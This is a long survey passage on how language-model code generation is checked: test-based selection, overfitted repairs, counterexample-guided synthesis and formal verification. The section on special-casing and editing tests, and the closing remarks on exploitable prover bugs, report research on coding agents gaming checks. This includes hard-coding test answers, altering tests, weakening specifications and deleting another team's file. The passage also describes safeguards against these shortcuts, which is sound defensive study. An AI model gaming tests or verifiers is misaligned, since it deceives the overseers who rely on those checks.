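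CodeT raised the share of HumanEval problems solved by OpenAI's strongest Codex model at the time from 47.0% to 65.8%. On CodeContests, a set of much harder contest problems, it raised the share only from 0.7% to 2.1%.

The method assumes that wrong programs rarely agree with one another. As with voting on outputs, that assumption fails when a description is easy to misread. One HumanEval task asks for the sum of the "first index value, last index value" of a list, which means the first number plus the last. Four programs added up the whole list instead and passed 138 tests, for a score of 552 (4 × 138). Three correct programs passed 158 tests and scored 474. With one of the weaker Codex models, CodeT chose a wrong program over a correct one on 53 of the 164 problems. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attributed about a fifth of these cases to vague descriptions, missed corner cases or missing import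 statements, and the rest to the model misunderstanding the problem.

The same agreement can also be used to judge the tests. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) compares a set of generated programs with a set of generated tests and discards the tests judged invalid based on how the two sets agree. The remaining tests go into the suite without being checked against a known solution.

### Comparing real outputs

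A system can also avoid predicting outputs. In *S\** (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a model writes 16 programs and repairs each one for up to two rounds using the public tests. The system then runs the programs on generated inputs and groups those that behave alike. For each pair of groups, a model writes inputs intended to tell them apart. The system runs a program from each group on these inputs, and the model decides from the actual outputs which program is better. The final answer comes from the group that wins the most comparisons.

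Choosing the correct output from two candidates is easier than working it out from scratch. For example, if two programs for the stretch problem return 1 and 2 on [1, −1] with k = 0, a model only has to notice that the whole list adds up to 0, which is within the limit, to see that 2 is right.

Li, Cao and colleagues compared four ways of choosing among eight programs on LiveCodeBench. These are the averages for four models:

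| Method of choosing | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Any program that passes the public tests | 53.8% |
| Most generated tests passed | 55.3% |
| Model compares the code | 55.7% |
| Model compares outputs on distinguishing inputs | 57.5% |

The paper reports 53.1% for generated tests and concludes that they didn't help, but the four models' results average 55.3%, so the tests did help a little, though less than comparing real outputs did. The whole range is less than four points, and the experiments were run only once. Using generated tests for repair, in addition to the public ones, brought no consistent gain.

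*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (Ouyang and Chen, 2026) removes the model from the selection step too. A fuzzer creates inputs that reach different parts of the code, and the system groups the programs by how they behave on those inputs. This takes much less compute because it uses no additional model calls. Without a model to break ties, the method has to rely on similarity between programs as a sign of correctness.

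### A search with its own test writer

*AdverMCTS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, ICML 2026) combines these ideas in a search that keeps adding new tests. It maintains a pool of programs that pass every test so far and looks for inputs on which they disagree. For each such input, it judges which output is correct and adds a test that later programs must pass. The search runs for 16 rounds, and one model writes the programs and tests and judges the outputs.

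Once the pool has at least two programs, the test writer reads them, chooses a strategy, such as using very large inputs, and writes several inputs. The system runs every program in the pool on each input and keeps the input that causes the most disagreement. The test writer earns a reward only if the programs disagree.

To pick the branch of reasoning that the next program will extend, the search maximizes

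Q + 4P · √N / (1 + n).

Q is the estimated value of the branch, P is the probability the model gives to that step of reasoning, N is the number of visits to the branching point, and n is the number of visits to this branch. The second term shrinks each time the search visits a branch, so the search also tries less-visited branches. The search lowers a branch's Q when its program fails an added test. The test writer has its own tree, which the system keeps from round to round so that later attacks can refine earlier ones.

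At the end, the system ranks all the programs by the share of visible tests they pass. Ties are common because there are at most five visible tests, and the system uses the added tests to break them.

Li, Liu and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 300 problems from APPS and 300 from TACO. The table shows the share of problems on which the final program passed all the hidden tests:

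| Method | APPS | TACO |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 25.7% | 21.0% |
| Best of 16 programs by visible tests | 36.3% | 24.3% |
| Search without the test writer | 43.3% | 31.0% |
| Search with the test writer, majority vote as judge | 43.7% | 32.7% |
| Search with the test writer, model as judge | 49.7% | 38.0% |
| Search without the test writer, all hidden tests visible | 55.3% | 43.7% |

The test writer added 6.4 points on APPS, or 19 problems. The last row shows the same search with nearly perfect tests. On both benchmarks, self-written tests achieved a little over half of the gain that those tests gave. This is a much better result than the repair loops got from self-written tests, and it came from a model with only 4 billion parameters.

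The results depended on how the correct output for each test was chosen. Li, Liu and colleagues checked the new tests on TACO against known correct programs. When the model judged the outputs, 79.9% of the tests were valid, compared with 37.9% when the most common output was taken as correct. Majority voting probably did so badly because the test writer looks for inputs on which many programs fail. On APPS, the test writer added almost nothing when the output was chosen by majority vote.

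A fifth of the judge's tests were still invalid, so they rejected some correct programs along with the wrong ones. Among programs that passed the visible tests, 291 were pseudo-correct and 274 were correct. The added tests caught 165 of the pseudo-correct programs (56.7%) but also failed 44 of the correct ones (16.1%). This raised the share of correct programs from 48% to 65%, but more than a third of the 356 programs that passed both sets of tests were still wrong.

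Searching harder for failures did not reduce that number. Allowing the test writer two attacks per round instead of one raised the share of the hardest APPS problems solved from 31% to 36%. Three or four attacks brought no further improvement and sometimes made the results worse. Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that a longer search turns up inputs on the edge of what the problem allows, where the judge is less reliable. When the test writer saw only the problem and not the programs, the share of APPS problems solved fell from 49.7% to 46.0%.

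*AdverMCTS* mainly selects programs and does not repair them. The model is told how earlier programs performed when it plans its next reasoning step, and penalties steer the search away from bad branches, but the model is never prompted to correct a faulty program using a failing test. If the search never generates a correct program, better tests can't produce one. Even with access to all the hidden tests, the search left 45% of the APPS problems unsolved.

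As noted in the first section, the test writer also can't detect an error that every program in the pool shares. If every program used a sliding window, the test writer would get no reward for trying [1, −1] with k = 0.

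## Repairs that pass the failing test without fixing the fault

A repair loop keeps a change if it makes the failing test pass and breaks none of the older tests. Such a change can still leave the fault in place. Researchers call this an overfitted repair because it fits the known tests but fails on other inputs.

### How a repair absorbs a failing test

The sliding-window program returns 1 on [1, −1] with k = 0, where the answer is 2. A model might notice that the whole list qualifies here, and add two lines at the top of the function:

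```python
    if sum(nums) <= k:
        return len(nums)
```

The new test now passes, and so do the three original ones. The added lines are correct, since no stretch can be longer than the whole list, but the window below them still drops numbers too early. On [1, −1, 2] with k = 0, the whole list sums to 2, so the check does nothing and the program returns 1 instead of 2, the length of the stretch [1, −1].

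The repair also makes the fault harder to find. The program is now right on every list of one or two numbers, so a search limited to such lists would find no failures. Of the 375 cases with three numbers from −2 to 2 and a k of 0, 1 or 2, the original program fails on 50 and the repaired one on 9.

A model can handle the next failing test the same way. The right answer for every list in this table is 2, but the program returns 1 for each list until the model adds a check that covers it.

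| Failing test (k = 0) | Check the repair adds | Program still fails on |
|---|---|---|
| [1, −1] | The whole list | [1, −1, 2] |
| [1, −1, 2] | All but the last number | [2, 1, −1] |
| [2, 1, −1] | All but the first number | [2, 1, −1, 2] |

With more checks of this kind, the program would still fail, but only on longer lists. A program that checked every stretch leaving out up to ten numbers would still fail on [1, −1] with six 2s on each side. Checking all stretches would be correct, but that is the slow program from earlier.

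A crude repair can make any program pass any test by checking for the test's input and returning the expected output, as in `if nums == [1, -1] and k == 0: return 2`. Adding one such line for each failing test makes them all pass. Passing the tests that the model saw is therefore weak evidence of a real repair.

### Program repair before language models

Automated repair tools had this problem long before language models wrote code. GenProg, one of the best known, starts with a program that fails at least one test. It generates many variants by deleting code or inserting code copied from elsewhere in the program, and searches for one that passes every test. Its developers reported fixing 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs.

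Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the 414 patches behind that result in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They called a patch plausible if it gave the right output on every test input, and then checked whether each plausible patch removed the bug. Of the 414 patches, 110 were plausible and only 5 were correct. Those 5 fixed two of the 105 bugs.

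Many of the other 304 patches passed because the test scripts checked too little. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program ended without reporting an error. For the programming language PHP, the test script was written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a patch that crashed the script could count as a success.

Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to deleting code or making a function stop early. Typically one test triggered a bug in a feature that no other test used, and removing the feature made the test pass. One patch for libtiff removed a faulty safety check and reopened a security hole. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. Kali found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3, while GenProg found plausible patches for 18 and correct ones for 2.

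Better tests did not help the repair tool GenProg produce correct patches. Qi and colleagues repaired the test scripts, added a test to expose each wrong patch, and ran the tool again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. The tests now rejected bad patches, but GenProg could seldom build a good one. Another tool's search included correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could generate only 3 of those patches. A language model does not share this limit, because it can write any code.

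Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured overfitting with tests that the repair tools had not used. They collected 998 buggy programs that students had written for six small assignments in a C course. Each assignment had two suites of six to ten tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment, and software generated most of the other from a model solution. They repaired each program with GenProg using one suite, then checked the result with the other.

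When the repair tool GenProg used the instructor's tests, its median patch passed all of them but only 75% of the held-out tests. A simpler tool that searched at random also had a median of 75% on the held-out tests. When the original program already passed most of its tests, the tools were about as likely to break a held-out test as to fix one. Most programs that language models write already pass most of their tests before repair.

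One assignment asked for the median of three numbers. A student's program failed only one of the generated tests, (2, 0, 1), which was also the only one whose second number was smaller than its first. GenProg's patch made the program return the third number in nearly all cases where the second was smaller than the first. That is correct for (2, 0, 1), but for (6, 2, 8) it returns 8 instead of 6. The patched program passed every generated test but failed two of the instructor's seven tests, while the original program failed only one of them.

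The students overfitted too, and their repairs did not do significantly better on the held-out tests than the tools'. Trimming GenProg's patches to the smallest edit that still passed the tests made no difference. Voting among several patches for the same program helped little or not at all, which fits the evidence that separately written programs share mistakes. Le, Thung and colleagues later found overfitting in tools that derive a repair by logical reasoning instead of searching for one.

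### Plausible and correct repairs by language models

Language models do much better than those tools, but a good share of their passing repairs are still wrong. In *DebugRepair*, Wu, Pei and colleagues (2026) describe a system that, like *TraceCoder*, has a model add print statements to a faulty function and use the printed values to repair it. They ran it on the Defects4J bugs, including 483 within a single function, and told the model which line was faulty. Two researchers compared each passing patch with the developers' fix, and a third settled disagreements.

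| Model | Bugs with a patch that passed all tests | Bugs with a correct patch | Share with no correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 283 | 224 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 359 | 295 | 18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 474 | 359 | 24% |

With GPT-5.5, the system produced a passing patch for 98% of the 483 bugs and a correct one for 74%, so the tests could catch few of the remaining failures. GPT-5.5 was the strongest model but did not have the smallest share of wrong repairs, perhaps because it found passing patches for harder bugs that the other two models could not patch. When a standard tool chose the suspicious line within the function, the share of wrong repairs rose to 29% for GPT-3.5 and 26% for DeepSeek-V3.

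These shares are generous, because the system produces several passing patches for a bug and Wu and colleagues count the bug as fixed if any one of them is correct. After the first passing patch, the system asks the model up to eight times for a different way to make the same repair. Without this step, GPT-3.5 had a correct patch for 173 of the 283 bugs, so a loop that stopped at the first pass would have been wrong on 39% of the bugs it appeared to fix. The alternatives raised the number to 224, but they all pass the same tests, so someone still has to identify the correct patch.

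Some patches are hard to judge. In one bug, a charting function turns a number into a shade of grey. It limits the number to a permitted range but then calculates the shade from the original number, so an input of −0.5 gives a shade of −127 and a crash. One patch instead limited the shade after calculating it. Wu and colleagues call this patch incorrect because it masks the symptom. But if the shade is proportional to the number, as those two figures suggest, limiting either one gives the same colour, and the patch would produce correct outputs. In a clearer case, a loop read characters from the wrong position and ran past the end of the text. A model added a check on the position but kept using the wrong position.

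The wrong patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, between a tenth and a fifth of the total, point to a problem of similar size.

### Special-casing and editing the tests

A model that adds the whole-list check may have misdiagnosed the fault. This is honest overfitting, and the change is still a narrow improvement. The line that returns 2 for exactly [1, −1] is special-casing, because it uses the test's answer without solving any part of the task. A coding agent with access to the test files can also change the expected 2 to a 1, delete the test, or weaken the script that runs it.

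Special-casing and editing the tests are forms of reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". Reward hacking is sometimes hard to distinguish from honest overfitting, because a narrow condition in the code does not show why the model wrote it. People and models that review transcripts can misjudge which one occurred, so Efroni plants shortcuts in coding tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one.

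Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% cheated. A repair loop that shows a model its own earlier attempts might have a similar effect if one of those attempts special-cased the tests, although Vaid's agents were copying one another.

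Cheating rates also differ greatly between models. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* published the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. The share was about 1% for OpenAI's two newest models and 19% for one of Google's. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 63% and the margins of error are wide.

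Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, counts more than test tampering as cheating. According to Faisal, an agent also cheats if it crosses a boundary or reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. The figures therefore measure a general tendency to take improper shortcuts, so the rate of special-casing in a repair loop could be higher or lower.

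Users report test tampering in everyday work as well. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, and a model labelled 45 of them as test tampering. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they can't be used to estimate how often test tampering happens.

### Safeguards and their costs

The most direct safeguard is to hide some of the discovered failures from the model and run them on the repaired program. Any hidden failure will expose a repair that only special-cases [1, −1]. The whole-list check is harder to detect because it fixes 41 of the 50 three-number cases on which the original program fails. One hidden test chosen at random from those 50 has an 18% chance of exposing it, four such tests have a 55% chance, and ten have an 86% chance.

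The hidden failing inputs should be the original ones, before shrinking. With the whole-list check, the program still returns 2 instead of 3 for the list [4, 9, −7, 1] with k = 3, which a generator found earlier, but it passes on the shrunken form, [1, −1] with k = 0.

Hiding failures leaves the model fewer examples from which to work out the fault. If the loop keeps asking for new repairs until one passes the hidden tests, passing them also becomes weaker evidence that the repair is correct, so the final judgement needs failures that the loop has not used. Smith and colleagues showed that held-out tests reveal overfitting, but they used them only to judge finished repairs, not inside a loop.

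Re-running all earlier tests takes only computing time, but it cannot catch the whole-list check, because that check never turns a right answer into a wrong one. The evidence on adding tests is mixed. Smith and colleagues found that repairs made with more of the test suite did better on the held-out tests. But *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017), an experiment on 224 Defects4J bugs, found that automatically generated tests could change a patch but were not effective at turning wrong patches into right ones. Such tests often take their expected outputs from the buggy program, so they share its mistakes.

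Special-casing is nearly useless against tests of a general property, because the inputs change from run to run. For example, reversing the list must not change the answer, but the program with the whole-list check returns 1 for [1, −1, 2] and 2 for [2, −1, 1]. However, finding a property that the specification guarantees takes work.

A repair can also overfit to a property. If a model runs the sliding window in both directions and returns the larger result, the program passes the original failing test and satisfies the reversal rule on every list, but it still fails on [1, −2, 1] with k = 0.

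Varying the failing input takes little computation and works well in this example. Adding one number from −2 to 2 at either end of [1, −1] gives ten new lists, and the program with the whole-list check fails on three of them. It fails on only 9 of the 375 three-number cases, so inputs close to a known failure are much better ones to try. Each new input needs a correct output, which the slow program provides here. If the model supplies several alternative repairs, as in *DebugRepair*, the loop can run them all on the new inputs and check further wherever their outputs differ. Wu and colleagues measured the benefit of generating alternatives but left the choice between them to people.

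The loop can stop a model from changing the tests by keeping them where the model has no permission to write and running a clean copy after every repair. The program that runs the tests should also be separate from the code under repair, or a patch could interfere with it as the PHP patches did. These measures don't prevent special-casing, which happens in the code under repair.

If the tests are locked and one of them is wrong, a model that wrote a correct program can pass that test only by breaking the program, as GPT-4o did with `can_arrange`. The loop therefore needs a way for the model to dispute a test without editing it, and a person or another oracle to decide whether the test is correct.

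## Checking all inputs with a verifier

A repair loop that searches for failing inputs by running tests stops when it finds none, so it can accept an overfitted program that still fails on untested inputs. A verifier reasons about the program and its specification instead of trying inputs one at a time. If it proves that no permitted input violates the specification, there are no failing inputs left to find.

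### Counterexample-guided synthesis

Researchers built a debugging loop around such a tool long before language models wrote code. Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006), had programmers write a "sketch", a program with holes in place of the tricky details. The programmer also defines the correct behaviour, for example with a slow reference program. A 2008 paper named the method counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS. It fills the holes in four steps:

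1. Start with one random input.
2. Find values for the holes that make the program right on every input collected so far. If there are none, stop, because no program of this form meets the specification.
3. Ask the verifier for any input on which the program violates the specification.
4. If there is one, add it to the collection and go back to step 2. If there is none, the program is finished.

A course at the University of Washington uses the loop to find a function that returns the sign of a number, starting from a template that allows 243 programs and with no inputs collected:

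| Round | Program proposed | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always 0 | 5, which should give 1 |
| 2 | 1 for positive numbers, otherwise 0 | −3, which should give −1 |
| 3 | −1 for negative numbers, 1 for positive, otherwise 0 | None |

Two counterexamples are enough because each one rules out every program that fails on that input, not just the program proposed last. *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2013) measured the number of rounds on 30 problems and found that it grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of possible programs. By the paper's fitted line, a sketch with 2^500 possible programs would need about 35 rounds.

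The loop works badly when each counterexample rules out few candidates. *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives the example of finding a constant c such that x never equals y + c. No such constant exists, because for any c, an input with x = y + c is a counterexample. But each counterexample eliminates only one constant, so the loop must try every constant before reporting that there is no solution.

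In practice, Solar-Lezama's system checked all inputs only up to a size the user chose. That is a complete check for functions on fixed-size numbers, but not for functions on lists of any length.

Step 3 can use any procedure that produces counterexamples, including automated test generation. The loop then runs as before, but a failing input may still exist when the search finds none. The repair loop in the first section is this version with a language model in place of step 2. Unlike the original step 2, a language model can produce a program that fails on inputs collected earlier, so the repair loop has to re-run the old tests. The model also can't establish that no solution exists.

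### Three claims about one program

For the stretch problem, write S(i, j) for the sum of the numbers from position i up to but not including position j. Positions start at 0, and S(i, i) is 0. Given a list of n numbers and a limit k ≥ 0, the result r is correct if both of these hold:

- There are i and j with 0 ≤ i ≤ j ≤ n, j − i = r and S(i, j) ≤ k.
- For all i and j with 0 ≤ i ≤ j ≤ n, if S(i, j) ≤ k, then j − i ≤ r.

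The first statement requires a qualifying stretch of length r, and the second rules out a longer one. The empty stretch always qualifies because k is not negative, so the smallest possible answer is 0. Together, the two statements are the postcondition, the part of a specification that the output has to satisfy. For [1, −1] with k = 0, the sliding window returns 1, which violates the second statement because the stretch given by i = 0 and j = 2 qualifies and has length 2.

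A loop can run any number of times, so proving something about it usually requires a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and that every pass keeps true. In the repaired program that compares every pair of running totals, the invariant is that before the pass for position i, `best` is the length of the longest qualifying stretch that starts before i, or 0 if there is none. This is true at first because nothing starts before position 0. Each pass tries every possible end for a stretch starting at i, which makes the statement true for i + 1. After the last pass, the invariant covers every start, so the program meets its specification.

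A proof of the sliding window would need a different invariant, that once the window has dropped a starting position, no later qualifying stretch begins there. This is true when the input has no negative numbers but false on [1, −1], so the proof would fail at the program's mistaken assumption. Verifiers of this kind can also fail to prove a correct program, as Solar-Lezama explains, so a failed proof doesn't always mean there is a bug.

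Here is how a proof compares with two kinds of testing for the running-totals program:

| Evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| It passed 300 random tests drawn from real use | With 95% confidence, it fails on less than about 1% of such inputs |
| It passed all 2,343 cases with up to four numbers from −2 to 2 and k from 0 to 2 | It is right on those cases |
| A verifier accepted a proof of the two statements | It is right on every list and every k ≥ 0 |

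The last section described a program that checks only stretches that leave out at most ten of the list's numbers. It would pass all 2,343 cases, because none of those lists has more than four numbers, and it would also pass the random tests if real lists are short. It can't be proved correct, because it fails on some longer lists.

### What a counterexample is worth

A verifier can reject an answer without explaining why, or it can supply a case where the answer fails. Hall and Eiers (2026) compared the two in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine, such as when an alarm has to sound, into logic. The model then answered 65 questions, each about what the machine must do in a given state.

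An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once, checked each answer. If the requirements did not guarantee the answer, the solver produced a state of the machine that met every requirement but contradicted the answer. The model had up to five repairs, with one of four kinds of feedback:

| Feedback after a wrong answer | Right at first | Right in the end |
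|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 55.4% |
| Generic rejection | 53.8% | 58.5% |
| The requirements it violated | 46.2% | 80.0% |
| The violated requirements and a counterexample | 46.2% | 98.5% |

With counterexamples, the model corrected 34 of its 35 wrong answers. With a generic rejection it corrected 3 of 30.

The model was answering questions about requirements, not writing programs, so these figures can't be applied to code repair. The counterexamples were also probably unusually helpful, because many answers depend on whether an alarm or a pump is on, and a counterexample that shows the alarm on nearly gives the answer away. A failing input for a program reveals the right output for one case, and the model still has to find a change that works for all the others. That may be why the test results in earlier sections helped much less.

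### How well models write verified programs

Most of this work uses Dafny, Verus or Lean. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus checks programs written in Rust. Both pass most of the reasoning to an SMT solver. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs, and a small core program called the kernel checks each step.

Until recently, models were poor at writing proofs. *VeriContest* (2026) tested ten models on about a thousand contest problems in Rust. The best score was 97.51% for writing the program, 57.16% for writing the specification, and 13.82% for proving a given program correct in Verus. Only 6.76% of attempts to do all three succeeded.

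The proof step has since become much easier. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues reported in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (October 2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved the given programs correct for all 1,007 problems. They translated the specifications and programs into Lean, which produced 1,325 theorems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

One program reverses a number's digits by moving them one at a time from one variable to another. Opus had to find the invariant that continuing from the current pair of values always leads to the expected answer. It then wrote about 150 lines of Lean in roughly two minutes, and the checker accepted its third submission.

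Much of the improvement came from letting the model try again. The *VeriContest* figures are for a single attempt, while Opus could run Lean without limit and had up to 40 official checks, though it never needed more than seven. Serbanuta and colleagues also ran Opus with Verus on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. The Verus proofs had been public for months, so some may have been in the model's training data, but nobody had published Lean proofs of these theorems. The researchers work for the company that makes the translation tool, but anyone can re-check a Lean proof.

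Cheaper models can do this too. On a sample of ten theorems, seven of nine models proved all ten at medium reasoning effort. Of the other two, GPT-6 Luna proved eight at its highest setting, and the older Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best single model solved about 89% of DafnyBench, a benchmark in which models fill in missing invariants and other hints in existing Dafny programs.

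In all these results the specification was given, and starting from the English description alone is still much harder. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) built a system of seven agents on Claude Opus 4.7 that writes the specification, program and proof. It succeeded in 7.79% of its attempts on the LeetCode part of *VeriContest*. Newer models would probably do better, since Opus 4.7 is older than the model that proved all the theorems.

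### Proofs of the wrong specification

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so an incomplete specification can let a wrong program pass. Without its second statement, the stretch specification would accept a program that always returned 0, and without its first, one that always returned the length of the list. Such gaps are easy to leave, and Solar-Lezama shows that even requiring a sorted list to be in order and contain the same values as the input is not enough. That rule would accept [1, 2, 3, 4, 4] as a sorted version of [3, 2, 4, 2, 1], although the input has two 2s and one 4.

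The word "verified" can therefore mean very little. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier method in which a model writes a program in Dafny and software then translates it into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for HumanEval, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. For these, Dafny had checked properties such as whether the program would finish, but not whether its answers were right. The example in the model's prompt had no postcondition either, so the model was not cheating by omitting them.

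The researchers' own system requires every proof to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11.48% of its verified programs for one set of Rust problems failed hidden tests, and 14.82% of those for the LeetCode problems did too. Wrong specifications are the most likely cause, though some failures could come from errors in the tests or in translating the programs into Rust.

Real software is harder to specify. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using the human fixes and hidden tests as guides. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85.0% of the tasks unaided and an average of 95.1% with the formal specifications, across three verification systems. Telling the model only which functions to change raised its score to 88.2%, so some of the gain came from that information. The specifications also contained details from the fixes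 and tests that the original issues may have left out.

When Opus wrote its own specification, it did no better than without one. A panel of models judged only 56% of its specifications adequate. Most of the rest were right about the functions they covered but left out other behaviour that the issue required, so a proof would not check that behaviour.

Ma and colleagues also had a model search for tests that Opus's accepted patches failed and the human fixes passed. These tests reduced Opus's score from 85.0% to 58.2%, so nearly a third of the accepted patches behaved differently from the human fix. The paper gives this share as 26.8%, but that is the drop in percentage points. Many of these differences, like those PatchDiff found, probably concern behaviour that the issue doesn't specify.

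Formalizing the same sentence several times can reveal ambiguities in it. Hall and Eiers had the model translate each dialysis requirement five times, then used the solver to look for a state on which two versions disagreed. It found one for 12 of the 64 requirements. For example, two requirements set limits for flows of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres a minute, and the translations differed at exactly 200. Even if all five versions agree, they may all misread the requirement in the same way.

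A model that has to produce a proof can choose a specification that is easy to satisfy. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) notes that weakened specifications occur in practice. This is like editing the tests, and the same safeguard works. Serbanuta and colleagues rejected any proof that came with a changed theorem.

### Testing the specification

Tests are useful here too, because a specification can be run on examples. A test for a postcondition pairs an input with a right or wrong output. For [1, 2, 3] with k = 3, the stretch specification should accept 2 and reject 1. Without its second statement, it accepts both, which shows that the specification is incomplete.

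Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, used such tests to grade 24 models. Each model read descriptions of 40 small programs and wrote the postconditions as Python functions, ten times per program. The researchers wrote 603 tests by hand, covering every branch of the programs. They then generated 1,662 more, and planted faults in the programs to get wrong outputs for some of these tests.

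The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote about 330 postconditions that passed the hand-written tests, but 32 of them (9.6%) failed once the generated tests were added. The hand-written tests had full branch coverage and still missed these faults, as often happens with ordinary code. The model dates from early 2025, so newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

No model solved the task of finding the string with the longest "stutter", a run of the same letter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 wrote postconditions that passed 93% of the task's tests but also counted repeated digits, such as "11". A proof based on one of these postconditions would certify a program that makes the same mistake.

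### Surroundings, speed and the checker

A proof about a program also depends on assumptions about the software around it. Ma and colleagues verified only the new code in each task and described the functions it calls with axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. They tested each axiom by running the real function on random inputs. Their proofs cover a version of the fix written for the verifier rather than the Python code that runs, so they compared the two on at least 100,000 generated inputs. Serbanuta and colleagues also relied on tests, running 19,555 cases to check their translations from Rust to Lean.

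Verified software can still fail outside the verified part. In early 2026, a Lean developer and Claude Code wrote lean-zip, a verified library for compressing data. Its main theorem states that compressing and then decompressing any data under about a billion bytes returns the original (*My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, 2026). *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports two bugs found by fuzzing the library over 105 million runs. One was a buffer overflow, a memory error that attackers can often exploit, in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. The other was in a part of the library that nobody had verified, and could make the library stop responding.

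The theorem also leaves much of the library's purpose unstated. A compressor that left the data unchanged would satisfy it.

The stretch specification doesn't limit running time, so both the slow program that adds up every stretch separately and the fast one that uses binary search satisfy it. Unless the specification includes such a limit, somebody has to measure the running time.

Finally, the checker can be wrong. In July 2026, the Lean developers fixed a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. A researcher had found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later, they fixed a second bug of this kind, which also got past the procedure recommended for checking untrusted proofs. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a short bogus proof that Lean displayed as correct.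 The cause was a bug in a text-handling function outside the kernel.

In his newsletter Computer Things, Hillel Wayne writes that verified code goes wrong because of a faulty prover much less often than for other reasons. A proof written in good faith is unlikely to trigger a prover bug, but a model that is rewarded for getting proofs accepted might find one, as models have found ways around tests. A second, independently written checker makes such bugs harder to exploit. The second checker that the Lean developers mention did not have the July 28 bug, but it had a different one, and a researcher built a proof that exploited both.
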